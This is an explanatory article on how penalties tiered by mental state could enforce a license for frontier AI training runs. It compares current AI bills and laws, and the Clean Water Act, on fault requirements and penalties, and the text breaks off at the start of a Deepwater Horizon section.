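# Tiered penalties by mental state for unlicensed frontier AI training

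## Background: training licenses, degrees of fault and kinds of penalty

Tiered penalties by mental state are penalties for a single forbidden act that rise with what the violator knew, intended or should have known. US environmental law has used them for decades. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a knowing polluter faces a heavier maximum penalty than a careless one. Some people want a rule that nobody may train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models without a government license, and tiered penalties could be used to enforce it. An honest miscalculation would then bring a civil fine, carelessness would be a misdemeanor, and a knowing or willful violation would be a felony. As of December 2026 Congress has passed no such rule, so most of the evidence on how the tiers would work comes from older fields of law.

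### What a license would cover

Training is the computation that turns data into a working AI model, and a frontier training run produces one of the most capable models. Under a licensing rule, a developer would apply to an agency, describe its plans and precautions, and wait for permission before starting the run, roughly as the builder of a nuclear reactor does. The agency could attach conditions to the license, refuse it, or later revoke it. Unlicensed training would mean starting or continuing a frontier training run without a license.

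OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Licensing has since lost political support. Several states now require developers to write and publish safety plans, but stricter state bills have failed. A license to train would go well beyond anything those states have enacted.

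Any licensing rule has to separate the few training runs that require permission from the many that do not. A developer needs the license before training, when there is no model to test for danger, so proposals tend to rely on a compute threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations above which the legal duty applies. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but more of it has generally meant a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. CSIS found that US bills often set high thresholds inspired by President Biden's Executive Order 14110, while the European Union's are lower and its regulators can also designate smaller models directly. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would license outside verifiers but not training runs, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

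A compute threshold has one property that matters a great deal for penalties. It is easy to cross without noticing.

### The arithmetic of one run

Take an invented developer with no license, and a law that requires one above 10^26 operations. The developer runs 20,000 chips for 150 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and 150 days is 12.96 million seconds, so at peak speed the total would be:

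20,000 × 10^15 × 12,960,000 ≈ 2.59 × 10^26 operations

No cluster runs at its peak speed, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. A run's utilization is the share of peak speed it achieves. This run totals about 1.04 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, which is over the threshold, and about 0.91 × 10^26 at 35%, which is under it. The total equals the threshold at about 38.6%. At 40%, the run crosses the threshold without any visible sign during day 145, with five days left.

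The FRONTIER Act's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which further train an existing model. If a licensing rule used the same definition, a developer who finished initial training at 0.91 × 10^26 operations would need a license after about fifteen more days of this training at the same pace.

### Degrees of fault

American lawyers take much of their vocabulary for fault from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal codes first produced in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Congress never adopted it. A federal commission once counted 78 different mental-state terms in the main criminal title of the US Code, according to *Mens Rea* (Foster 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. The Supreme Court nonetheless consults the Model Penal Code for guidance, and the code's four levels of fault (negligence,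 recklessness, knowledge and purpose) are the clearest place to start.

Strict liability ranks below all four and is liability for the act alone. A developer would be liable if it ran a computation of more than 10^26 operations without a license, whatever its state of mind. The Code mostly confines strict liability to minor offenses that it classes as "violations".

Under the Code, people are negligent when they should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but are not, and their failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. This test is more demanding than the one in civil law, where negligence is any failure to take reasonable care. Legislatures that want something closer to the Code's test often write "gross negligence".

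A developer is reckless if it is aware of a substantial risk that the run will cross the threshold and continues without a good reason to take that risk. A developer acts with knowledge if it is aware that the total is over the threshold. Where the law concerns a result, such as someone's death, knowledge means awareness that the result is practically certain.

The highest level is purpose, which the Code defines as having the conduct or the result as one's "conscious object". Purpose in this sense need not be sinister, since everyone who trains a model does so on purpose. A hostile purpose, such as training a model in order to attack people with it, would deserve the harshest treatment. Proving a higher level also proves the lower ones, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge has also met a requirement of recklessness or negligence.

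The Code's drafters deliberately left "willful" off this list, although legislatures often use the word and usually mean something worse than "knowing". Judge Learned Hand told the chief drafter, Herbert Wechsler, "It's an awful word!" and said it would be the first he removed if he could purge the index. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated the story with approval in *United States v. Starnes* (2009) and found at least three readings in the case law. A willful act may be simply deliberate, one that the person knows to be unlawful in some general sense, or one that the person knows to violate a specific law. The Code treats a willfulness requirement as met by knowledge unless the legislature evidently wanted more. The Ninth Circuit's *Willfully*, a comment for trial judges, offers no general definition because the meaning depends on the statute. Below, "willfulness" means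 acting with knowledge that the conduct is unlawful, which is the second reading and the usual one in regulatory crimes.

### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

Knowing and willful violations usually differ in what the violator knew about the law. A developer that knows its run will total 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and knows it has no license, commits a knowing violation even if it has never heard of the licensing rule, because ignorance of the law is ordinarily no excuse.

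The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998), concerned a man who dealt in guns without a federal license. He used straw purchasers, people who bought pistols on his behalf, to get guns in Ohio. He promised them that he would file off the serial numbers, and he resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. The evidence showed that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. The Court upheld his conviction for "willfully" dealing without a license, because the word required only knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. It distinguished its earlier decisions on tax and currency-reporting crimes, where it had required knowledge of the specific legal duty because such technical rules might ensnare people engaged in apparently innocent conduct.

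*Bryan* would probably help prosecutors less in AI cases than in gun cases. Selling guns with filed-off serial numbers on a street corner looks illegal whichever statute applies, while training a model in a data center looks like ordinary business. A developer who had never heard of the license rule would usually have no reason to think the training run was unlawful, so to prove willfulness, prosecutors would often have to prove that somebody knew the rule.

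A penalty for knowing violations also raises the question of which facts the violator must know. To prove unlicensed training, the prosecution must establish three elements: the training itself, a total above the threshold, and the absence of a license. Foster describes a presumption in federal courts that a mental-state requirement applies to each element that separates criminal from innocent conduct. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a case about gun possession by an immigrant unlawfully in the country, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew his immigration status, because possessing a gun can be entirely innocent. Training a model can be too, so if Congress punished "knowingly" training without a license, a court following *Rehaif* would probably require proof that the developer knew its total was above the threshold.

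The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a set of model jury instructions, lets jurors find knowledge through "willful blindness" if the defendant personally believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Foolishness or recklessness is not enough.

### Kinds of penalty, and who can be charged

A civil penalty is a fine imposed without a criminal conviction. The government generally has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it must show that the violation more likely than not occurred. Misdemeanors and felonies are crimes. Under federal law, a misdemeanor is punishable by up to a year in prison and a felony by more than a year. Both require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, including proof of the defendant's mental state, which jurors normally have to infer from what the defendant said and did. Berris and Foster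 (2024) note in *Components of Federal Criminal Law* that criminal statutes can also provide for forfeiture of assets and restitution.

The difference between the two standards of proof can decide a case. Suppose the invented developer's logs are gone, and the remaining evidence makes it 70% likely that utilization was above 38.6%. That evidence would support a civil penalty but not a conviction of any grade, however guilty the developer's state of mind.

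The government could charge the company, individuals, or both, though only individuals can be sent to prison. Federal law treats a corporation as a "person". Foster explains that courts attribute an employee's mental state to the company when the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This holds even if company policy forbade the act.

Large organizations raise a further difficulty because their knowledge is divided among employees. An engineer may know the utilization figure while a lawyer knows the license rule, and the two may never speak. At least one federal appeals court has been willing to combine what different employees knew. Others have been doubtful, particularly about mental states beyond knowledge. The Model Penal Code is narrower still, making a company liable for most crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorized,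 carried out or recklessly tolerated the offense.

### Five versions of the same run

In this example, the hypothetical run finishes at 40% utilization, with a total of 1.04 × 10^26 operations and no license. Only what the developer knew varies from case to case.

1. The careful developer projected 35% utilization from earlier runs on the same chips and had a second team check the estimate. A fault in its monitoring software hid the true figure until the run was over. It is not at fault, and only strict liability reaches it.
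2. The careless developer never estimated or measured its total. Anyone operating 20,000 chips should have, so this is at least negligence. If its managers suspected that the run might cross the line and let it continue, they were reckless.
3. The knowing developer watched the total pass 10^26 on day 145 and kept going. It knew it had no license, but had never learned that the law required one.
4. The concealing developer knew the total and the license rule, and hid the run from the agency. This is a willful violation.
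5. The endangering developer knew the total, and also knew from its own tests that the model put other people in danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers call this knowing endangerment.

The five developers don't fall on a single scale, because the concealing developer knows more about the law while the endangering developer knows more about the harm, and a developer could be either one without being the other. A developer can also change category during training. If the careful developer had found its software fault on day 146 and continued to day 150, its last days of training would have been a knowing violation. None of the five wants to hurt anybody. A developer that did would probably be committing other crimes as well, regardless of the license rule.

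### The case for tiers, and the worry about them

All five developers used the same chips for the same number of days and lacked the same license. If they all faced the same penalty, Congress would have to either ruin the careful developer or let the one that endangered others off lightly. Tiered penalties avoid that choice by setting punishment in proportion to blame, while still penalizing every violation.

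The lowest tier needs defending because it punishes people who did nothing blameworthy. The usual defense, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, is that strict liability tends to cover things like explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that people should expect regulation. That reasoning applies fairly well to frontier AI training, because assembling 20,000 chips takes deliberate effort. Congress has also long debated mental-state requirements in general. Reformers argue that crimes with weak requirements don't give people fair notice, while their opponents reply that stronger requirements would let corporate wrongdoers escape liability. A tiered scheme partly addresses both concerns by fining blameless violators and reserving prison for blameworthy ones.

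The worry is that every boundary between tiers adds another issue to litigate, and courts do not draw these boundaries reliably. Foster gives the example of two appeals courts that interpreted the same wording differently in a federal arson statute, which punishes "willfully and maliciously" burning a building. In the Tenth Circuit case, a student broke into a school and set fire to records in the principal's office, and the fire spread. The court upheld the conviction because the student was aware that the building was practically certain to burn. In a case with similar facts, the Ninth Circuit held that the statute did not require this awareness and that intentionally lighting the fire without justification was enough.

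The line between recklessness and knowledge is also hard to draw. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise, while disregarding a "substantial" risk of it is only recklessness. Critics have long called that distinction narrow, and the Code gives no number for either phrase. Suppose a developer's engineers put the chance of crossing 10^26 at 60%, and the company goes ahead. If recklessness carries a fine and knowledge a prison term, the penalty would depend on whether a jury considered 60% a high probability or only a substantial risk.

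## Mental states and penalties in current AI laws and bills

Frontier AI legislation mostly avoids distinctions between mental states. The usual penalty in an AI statute or bill is a civil fine that applies regardless of what the developer knew. Only a few texts provide for prison, mostly for people who defy a direct government order. The rules most comparable to a training license cover releasing models, publishing safety plans and reporting accidents.

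### Fines that ignore state of mind

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) has about the simplest civil penalty of any of these texts. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, with the power to prohibit release. Anyone who failed to comply with any part of the bill, or with the office's regulations, would owe up to $1,000,000 a day. The penalty clause mentions no mental state, and under it the office "shall" issue a fine, so even a blameless violator would have to pay something, though perhaps very little. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

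Besides developers, the fine would have applied to owners of large data centers who failed to report them, and to sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing who failed to check the identity of foreign customers. A data center counted as large if it could perform 10^20 operations per second. The hypothetical developer's 20,000 chips perform at most 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the threshold, so it could have trained a model past 10^26 operations in a data center that did not have to be reported.

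The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing program before deployment and to hand over information on request. Violators would owe at least $1,000,000 a day, with no maximum. A minimum that high is hard to fit into a tiered scheme, because it would apply even to a developer misled about its model's true size by faulty software. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

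The July 2026 House text of the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty but no minimum for most violations. Developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The penalty for breaching these duties would be up to $1,000,000, and each day of a continuing breach would count as a new violation. The same maximum would apply to the very largest developers if they breach their duties to the outside verifiers who assess them. The bill lists no factors for setting the amount, so a judge could consider the developer's carelessness or honesty but would not have to.

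State laws are similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum therefore rises with repetition, which is easier to prove than a state of mind. The version that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which the governor negotiated down. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual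 independent audits from 2028.

These laws often use a developer's revenue or spending to determine who is liable. The California and New York fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have had both gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related spending over the previous three years, so a laboratory with no product could spend $5 billion on training and still not count as large. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left an even wider gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft included a $50 million revenue minimum in its basic definition of a frontier developer, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. A licensing rule should probably avoid revenue tests, since a company that trains in secret may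 well have no customers.

### Where fault enters a civil rule

Some civil rules, mostly those about false statements, do depend on what the developer knew. The July text from the House of Representatives forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in its report on a new model. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. That excuse adds little, since a developer who knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it reasonably and in good faith.

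California's SB 53 has nearly the same excuse but does not require the developer to have acted "knowingly". A large developer is therefore liable for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was both honest and reasonable. An honest but unreasonable statement brings a fine, so the standard is in effect negligence.

The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about whether a developer must know that a statement is false to be liable for it. Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement naming their owners, offices and contacts, and false information in it would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day whether or not the developer knew it was false. As worded, the bill would make a developer liable for misspelling an owner's name, but liable for misdescribing its safety tests only with proof that it knew the description was false.

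A law can also put the fault requirement in the duty instead of the penalty. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The deadline therefore applies to a company that has the facts but fails to draw the obvious conclusion, but not yet to one that has noticed nothing, even though the penalty clause mentions no mental state. A licensing statute could do the same by requiring a developer to apply as soon as it has information from which a reasonable engineer would conclude that the run will cross the threshold.

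Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum is the same for both mental states, and the Commission sets the amount of each fine based on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

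This fault requirement is probably not hard to meet. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. The court added that regulators need not show any knowledge on management's part. If courts read Article 101 the same way, the American problem of knowledge split between an engineer who knows the total and a lawyer who knows the rule would mostly disappear. The Commission gained its power to fine these providers on August 2, 2026.

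### Prison for defying an order

The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 also included a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who "knowingly deployed" a model after the new office had prohibited its release. Knowledge would have been easy to prove, because the office had to notify the developer of the prohibition and explain it. The clause does not provide for a fine, so a convicted company could have been fined only under the general federal statute on criminal fines.

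The House of Representatives took a similar approach with emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary may first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who has actual notice of it and works with them on the suspended activity.

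Violating the order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10,000,000 per violation per day, with no mental state required. A person who "willfully" violates it, or willfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could be fined up to $1,000,000 per violation and imprisoned for up to ten years. The maximum criminal fine is a tenth of the maximum civil penalty for a single day, so a prosecution would add little to what a company owes, but it would expose individuals to prison, including executives who order a violation that others carry out.

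In both bills, nobody can commit the main crime until the government has contacted a named developer, which settles most of the hard questions about mental state in advance. Prosecutors would not need to reconstruct utilization figures to show that the defendant knew the run's total compute, and a defendant who had received the order could hardly claim not to know about it. A developer can violate a licensing requirement without any such contact, and the government may learn of a run months after it crosses the threshold. Ten years for defying an order is therefore a weak precedent for ten years for training without a license, even though both would be felonies and both clauses might use the same adverb for the required mental state.

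Neither bill has a misdemeanor for carelessness, because a company that has received an order will seldom violate it by accident. The July FRONTIER Act has one exception, since an emergency order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A company could violate that rule by failing to check where its training data came from, and it would face the $10,000,000 maximum but no criminal charge.

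The same bill also uses "willful" in a second, narrower sense. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that phrase from a federal statute on emergency medical products, where it means intentionally pursuing a wrongful purpose, knowingly and without justification, while disregarding an obvious risk that makes harm highly probable. The victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. *Bryan* suggests that knowledge of unlawfulness would be enough under the emergency-order clause, but the clause doesn't specify which sense applies, so anyone drafting a licensing law would be wise to define the word.

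Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier model safety, would have required developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means willfully stating as true something one knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. Critics warned that founders could go to jail for wrong predictions about their models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that an honest mistake is not perjury. He removed the perjury provision in August 2024 anyway, leaving only civil penalties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A misdemeanor for careless training would probably meet stronger resistance, since even a crime limited to deliberate lies was hard to defend.

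### Whether any text punishes training itself

Of the American bills, the July FRONTIER Act comes closest to penalizing unlicensed training. Under the House text, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty is $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, regardless of the developer's mental state. The statement is not a license, because the developer only has to file it and pay a fee, and the bill gives the government no power to refuse it.

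It is unclear whether the rule covers a model still in training. The bill defines "deploy" but not "develop", which ordinarily includes training. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, and the underlying definition of a foundation model requires that somebody has made the model available or used it in commerce. On a literal reading, the hypothetical developer has no frontier model before day 145, and perhaps none until somebody uses it, so it would owe the daily penalty for at most six days of a 150-day run. A court might well prefer a broader reading, since the definition of a frontier developer includes one that has "initiated the training" of such a model. A licensing law could avoid the problem by forbidding developers to start any run that they intend, or should expect, to exceed the threshold.

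The amount of the penalty is also uncertain. The general penalty of up to $1,000,000 a day applies to a developer that violates "this section", which includes the disclosure rule. Courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one, so $10,000 is more likely. But a prosecutor or state attorney general would have a reason to argue for the general penalty, which is up to a hundred times as large.

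The same weakness is more obvious in S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill. It defines developers to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, and its safety standards apply during training. But it covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it to itself would have had a good argument that the bill did not apply.

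The EU's AI Act can require developers to notify the European Commission during training. A provider must do so within two weeks after its model meets the criterion for "systemic risk", or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the criterion. The invented run would pass 10^25 on about day 15. If the developer planned to sell the model in Europe, its notice would be due by about day 29, with more than four months of training left, or earlier if it knew the total in advance. A careless failure to notify could bring a fine under Article 101, but the training itself would remain lawful.

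SB 1047 would also have imposed duties before training began, including a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, its final version allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. No other text discussed here ties the maximum fine to the size of the training run.

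The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went furthest with its April 2024 model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have required a federal permit to train the systems of highest concern and included criminal provisions, but Congress did not take it up. Some export rules already in force cover certain training work done for foreign customers, but they were written to control who gets a technology, not whether an American company may train a model in the United States.

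### The bills of December 2026

Three newer bills come closer to licensing, though none requires a license to train. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a training license. Schiff introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Knowledge would be easier to prove than under a training license, because a company rarely releases a model by accident and will know whether it has asked for permission.

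The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have models tested before both internal and external use. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. The government's AI testing center could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. If such a limit covered computing power, exceeding it would closely resemble unlicensed training and raise the same questions about miscounted operations. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but the release gives no penalty amounts.

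Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan cosponsored the July version, H.R. 9925, which had five original cosponsors according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision, but Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

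None of the three is law, and the recent record of AI bills in Congress is not encouraging. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, senators also expected no movement on Senator John Kennedy's planned AI "kill switch" bill or the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and was still a discussion draft in early December. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

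### How many tiers the texts have

The table below compares seven texts and leaves out the three December bills, whose sponsors may still amend them. A criminal clause in any of those bills would change the count.

Four of the seven laws and bills impose only civil fines: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the California and New York laws, and the EU's AI Act. The other three also create a crime. Early SB 1047 made it a crime to lie to the state, while its fines were for safety failures. Only S. 5616 and the July FRONTIER Act attach both a civil fine and a felony to the same act, defying the government's decision about a particular model, so they are the only real examples of tiers by mental state.

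None of the seven laws and bills has three penalty tiers, and none makes negligence a crime. Negligence appears only in the EU's rule, which punishes it with a fine. None makes it a crime simply to begin training without permission. Under the July FRONTIER Act, continuing to train could be a felony, but only after the Secretary had ordered the developer to stop.

| Text | Forbidden act | Mental state | Penalty | Who is liable | Status in December 2026 |
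|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 | Deploying a prohibited model | Knowledge | Up to 10 years in prison | Any person | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 5616 | Any failure to comply | None | Up to $1,000,000 a day | Developers, data-center owners, chip sellers, cloud providers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| House of Representatives FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developing, deploying or operating a model without a disclosure statement | None | $10,000 a day | Large developers | Not enacted; revised bill followed |
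| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Breaking transparency and reporting rules | None, but knowledge for false statements in model reports | Up to $1,000,000 per violation per day | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Not enacted; revised bill followed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Violating an emergency order | None | Up to $10,000,000 per violation per day | Anyone the order binds | Not enacted; revised bill followed |
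| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Violating an emergency order, or directing a violation | Willfulness | Up to 10 years in prison and $1,000,000 per violation | Any person | Not enacted; revised bill followed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying without taking part in federal testing, or refusing information | None | At least $1,000,000 a day | Developers and deployers | Not enacted |
| California SB 1047, early drafts | Falsely certifying compliance | Knowledge and willfulness, as for perjury | Up to 4 years in prison | The person who certifies | Perjury clause removed, then bill vetoed, in 2024 |
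| California SB 53 | Not publishing, not reporting, false statements, or breaking one's own safety framework | None, but reasonable good-faith statements are excused | Up to $1,000,000 per violation | Large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Breaking safety-framework and incident-reporting rules | None | Up to $1,000,000, then $3,000,000 for later violations | Large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
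| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | Intention or negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model providers | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

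## How the Clean Water Act grades its penalties

The Clean Water Act forbids discharging a pollutant from a pipe, ditch or other "point source" into American waters without a permit, or in breach of one. Penalties for this one act range from fines without proof of fault to fifteen years in prison. The main penalties are in section 1319 of Title 33 of the U.S. Code.

Suppose a factory with no permit releases solvent into a river. The same release carries different penalties depending on the mental state behind it. If a sound pipe cracked without warning, the factory owes at most a civil penalty. If a worker forgot to close a valve, the release is a misdemeanor. If the manager ordered it, it is a felony with up to three years in prison, and if the manager also knew that it put swimmers in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the maximum is fifteen years. According to a summary by the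 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the misdemeanor and the three-year felony have the same elements, except that the misdemeanor requires negligence and the felony requires knowledge.

The table gives the maximums in force in 2026, and the minimums where there are any.

| Penalty | Mental state | First offense | Repeat offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty, class I | None | Up to $27,378 per violation and $68,445 in total | Same |
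| Administrative penalty, class II | None | Up to $27,378 a day and $342,218 in total | Same |
| Civil penalty in court | None | Up to $68,445 a day for each violation | Same |
| Negligent violation | Negligence | $2,500 to $25,000 a day, up to 1 year in prison, or both | Up to $50,000 a day, 2 years, or both |
| Knowing violation | Knowledge | $5,000 to $50,000 a day, up to 3 years in prison, or both | Up to $100,000 a day, 6 years, or both |
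| Knowing endangerment | Knowledge of the violation and of the danger | Up to $250,000, 15 years in prison, or both; up to $1,000,000 for an organization | Double |
| False statements and tampering | Knowledge | Up to $10,000, 2 years in prison, or both | Up to $20,000 a day, 4 years, or both |

### Fines without proof of fault

EPA can impose the administrative penalties itself after offering the violator a hearing, which is more formal for class II penalties. It must go to court for anything larger. Blame still affects the amount, because EPA must consider the violator's "degree of culpability" when it sets an administrative penalty. A judge must consider "good-faith efforts to comply", the seriousness of the violation, the violator's record and any money it saved.

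The statute's text still sets the maximum civil penalty in court at $25,000 a day, but agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation. The current amounts, listed in the eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*, date from January 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using them because the law bases the adjustment on October price data, and a government shutdown had left none for October 2025.

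The inflation adjustment covers only civil penalties. The criminal fines are still at their 1987 levels, so the daily maximum for a blameless violation ($68,445) is now higher than the daily maximum for a first knowing one ($50,000). General federal sentencing law partly corrects this by letting courts fine a company up to $200,000 for a misdemeanor of this kind and $500,000 for a felony, or up to twice the financial gain or loss from the crime, if any of those is higher than the Act's own maximum. Still, an AI law that copies these tiers should index its criminal fines as well.

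### The 1987 amendments

Until 1987 the Act had a single crime for illegal discharges, a misdemeanor covering anyone who "willfully or negligently" violated it and punishable by a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison. A manager who secretly dumped waste faced the same maximum as one who forgot to check a valve. The Water Quality Act of 1987 kept those penalties for negligent violations only and added two felonies, for knowing violations and knowing endangerment. It also raised the civil maximum from $10,000 to $25,000 a day and let EPA impose penalties without going to court. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), the Ninth Circuit explained that Congress had thought higher penalties necessary to deter polluters.

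Congress dropped the word "willfully" in the same amendments. The felony requires a polluter to act knowingly, which most appeals courts have read as knowing the facts, not the law. A polluter who knows the rule and defies it therefore faces the same maximum penalty as one who has never heard of it.

The Act has no crime of recklessness, so a reckless polluter who lacks knowledge commits only a misdemeanor. In 1996 a federal judge fined three companies $25 million each for a spill of more than 750,000 gallons of oil off Puerto Rico. The judge called the conduct "recklessly negligent," but the companies' Clean Water Act conviction was for a misdemeanor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Guilty Plea by Transocean Deepwater, Inc* (2013).

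A second conviction doubles most of the maximums. A second conviction for negligence carries up to two years in prison, which makes the offense a felony under the usual federal definition. The doubling applies only to a repeat of the same kind of crime, so a company with a conviction for negligence faces the ordinary maximum for its first knowing violation.

Knowing endangerment has the strictest mental-state requirement. To convict an individual, prosecutors must prove that the defendant actually knew or believed that the violation put another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not attribute a colleague's knowledge to the defendant, but they may use circumstantial evidence, including evidence that the defendant took steps to avoid learning the truth.

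### False records and responsible officers

Polluters mostly measure their own discharges. Under section 1318, EPA must require operators to keep records, install monitoring equipment, take samples and report the results, as needed to enforce the Act. Its inspectors may enter the premises and take their own samples. Companies can keep trade secrets out of the public record, but not their discharge data.

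A regulator that relies on a company's own figures needs a penalty for falsifying them. The Clean Water Act makes it a felony to knowingly make a false material statement in a required document or to knowingly tamper with a required monitoring device. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any discharge was illegal. The ordinary tiers also cover violations of section 1318, so an operator who negligently fails to take required samples commits a misdemeanor even if the water was clean.

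The criminal tiers apply to any "person", which the Act defines to include "any responsible corporate officer". The idea of holding such officers liable comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. Under the Clean Water Act, an executive with such authority cannot avoid liability by arguing that the crime was committed by the company or by the worker who released the pollutant.

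Prosecutors must still prove a mental state under the officer clause. In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical company's founder whose employees had discharged industrial waste into a sewer. Under the trial judge's instructions, the jury could convict him as a responsible officer only if he knew about the discharges, had the authority and capacity to prevent them, and failed to do so. When the clause is combined with negligence, an executive who should have supervised more carefully might be guilty without knowing of the discharge. In an AI company, a similar clause would cover whoever had the authority to stop the training run, which would usually include the chief executive.

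### The tiers after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas rushed up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven men died, and about 3.19 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf over 87 days. BP operated the well and owned 65% of it, and two investors, Anadarko and MOEX, owned the rest. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew.

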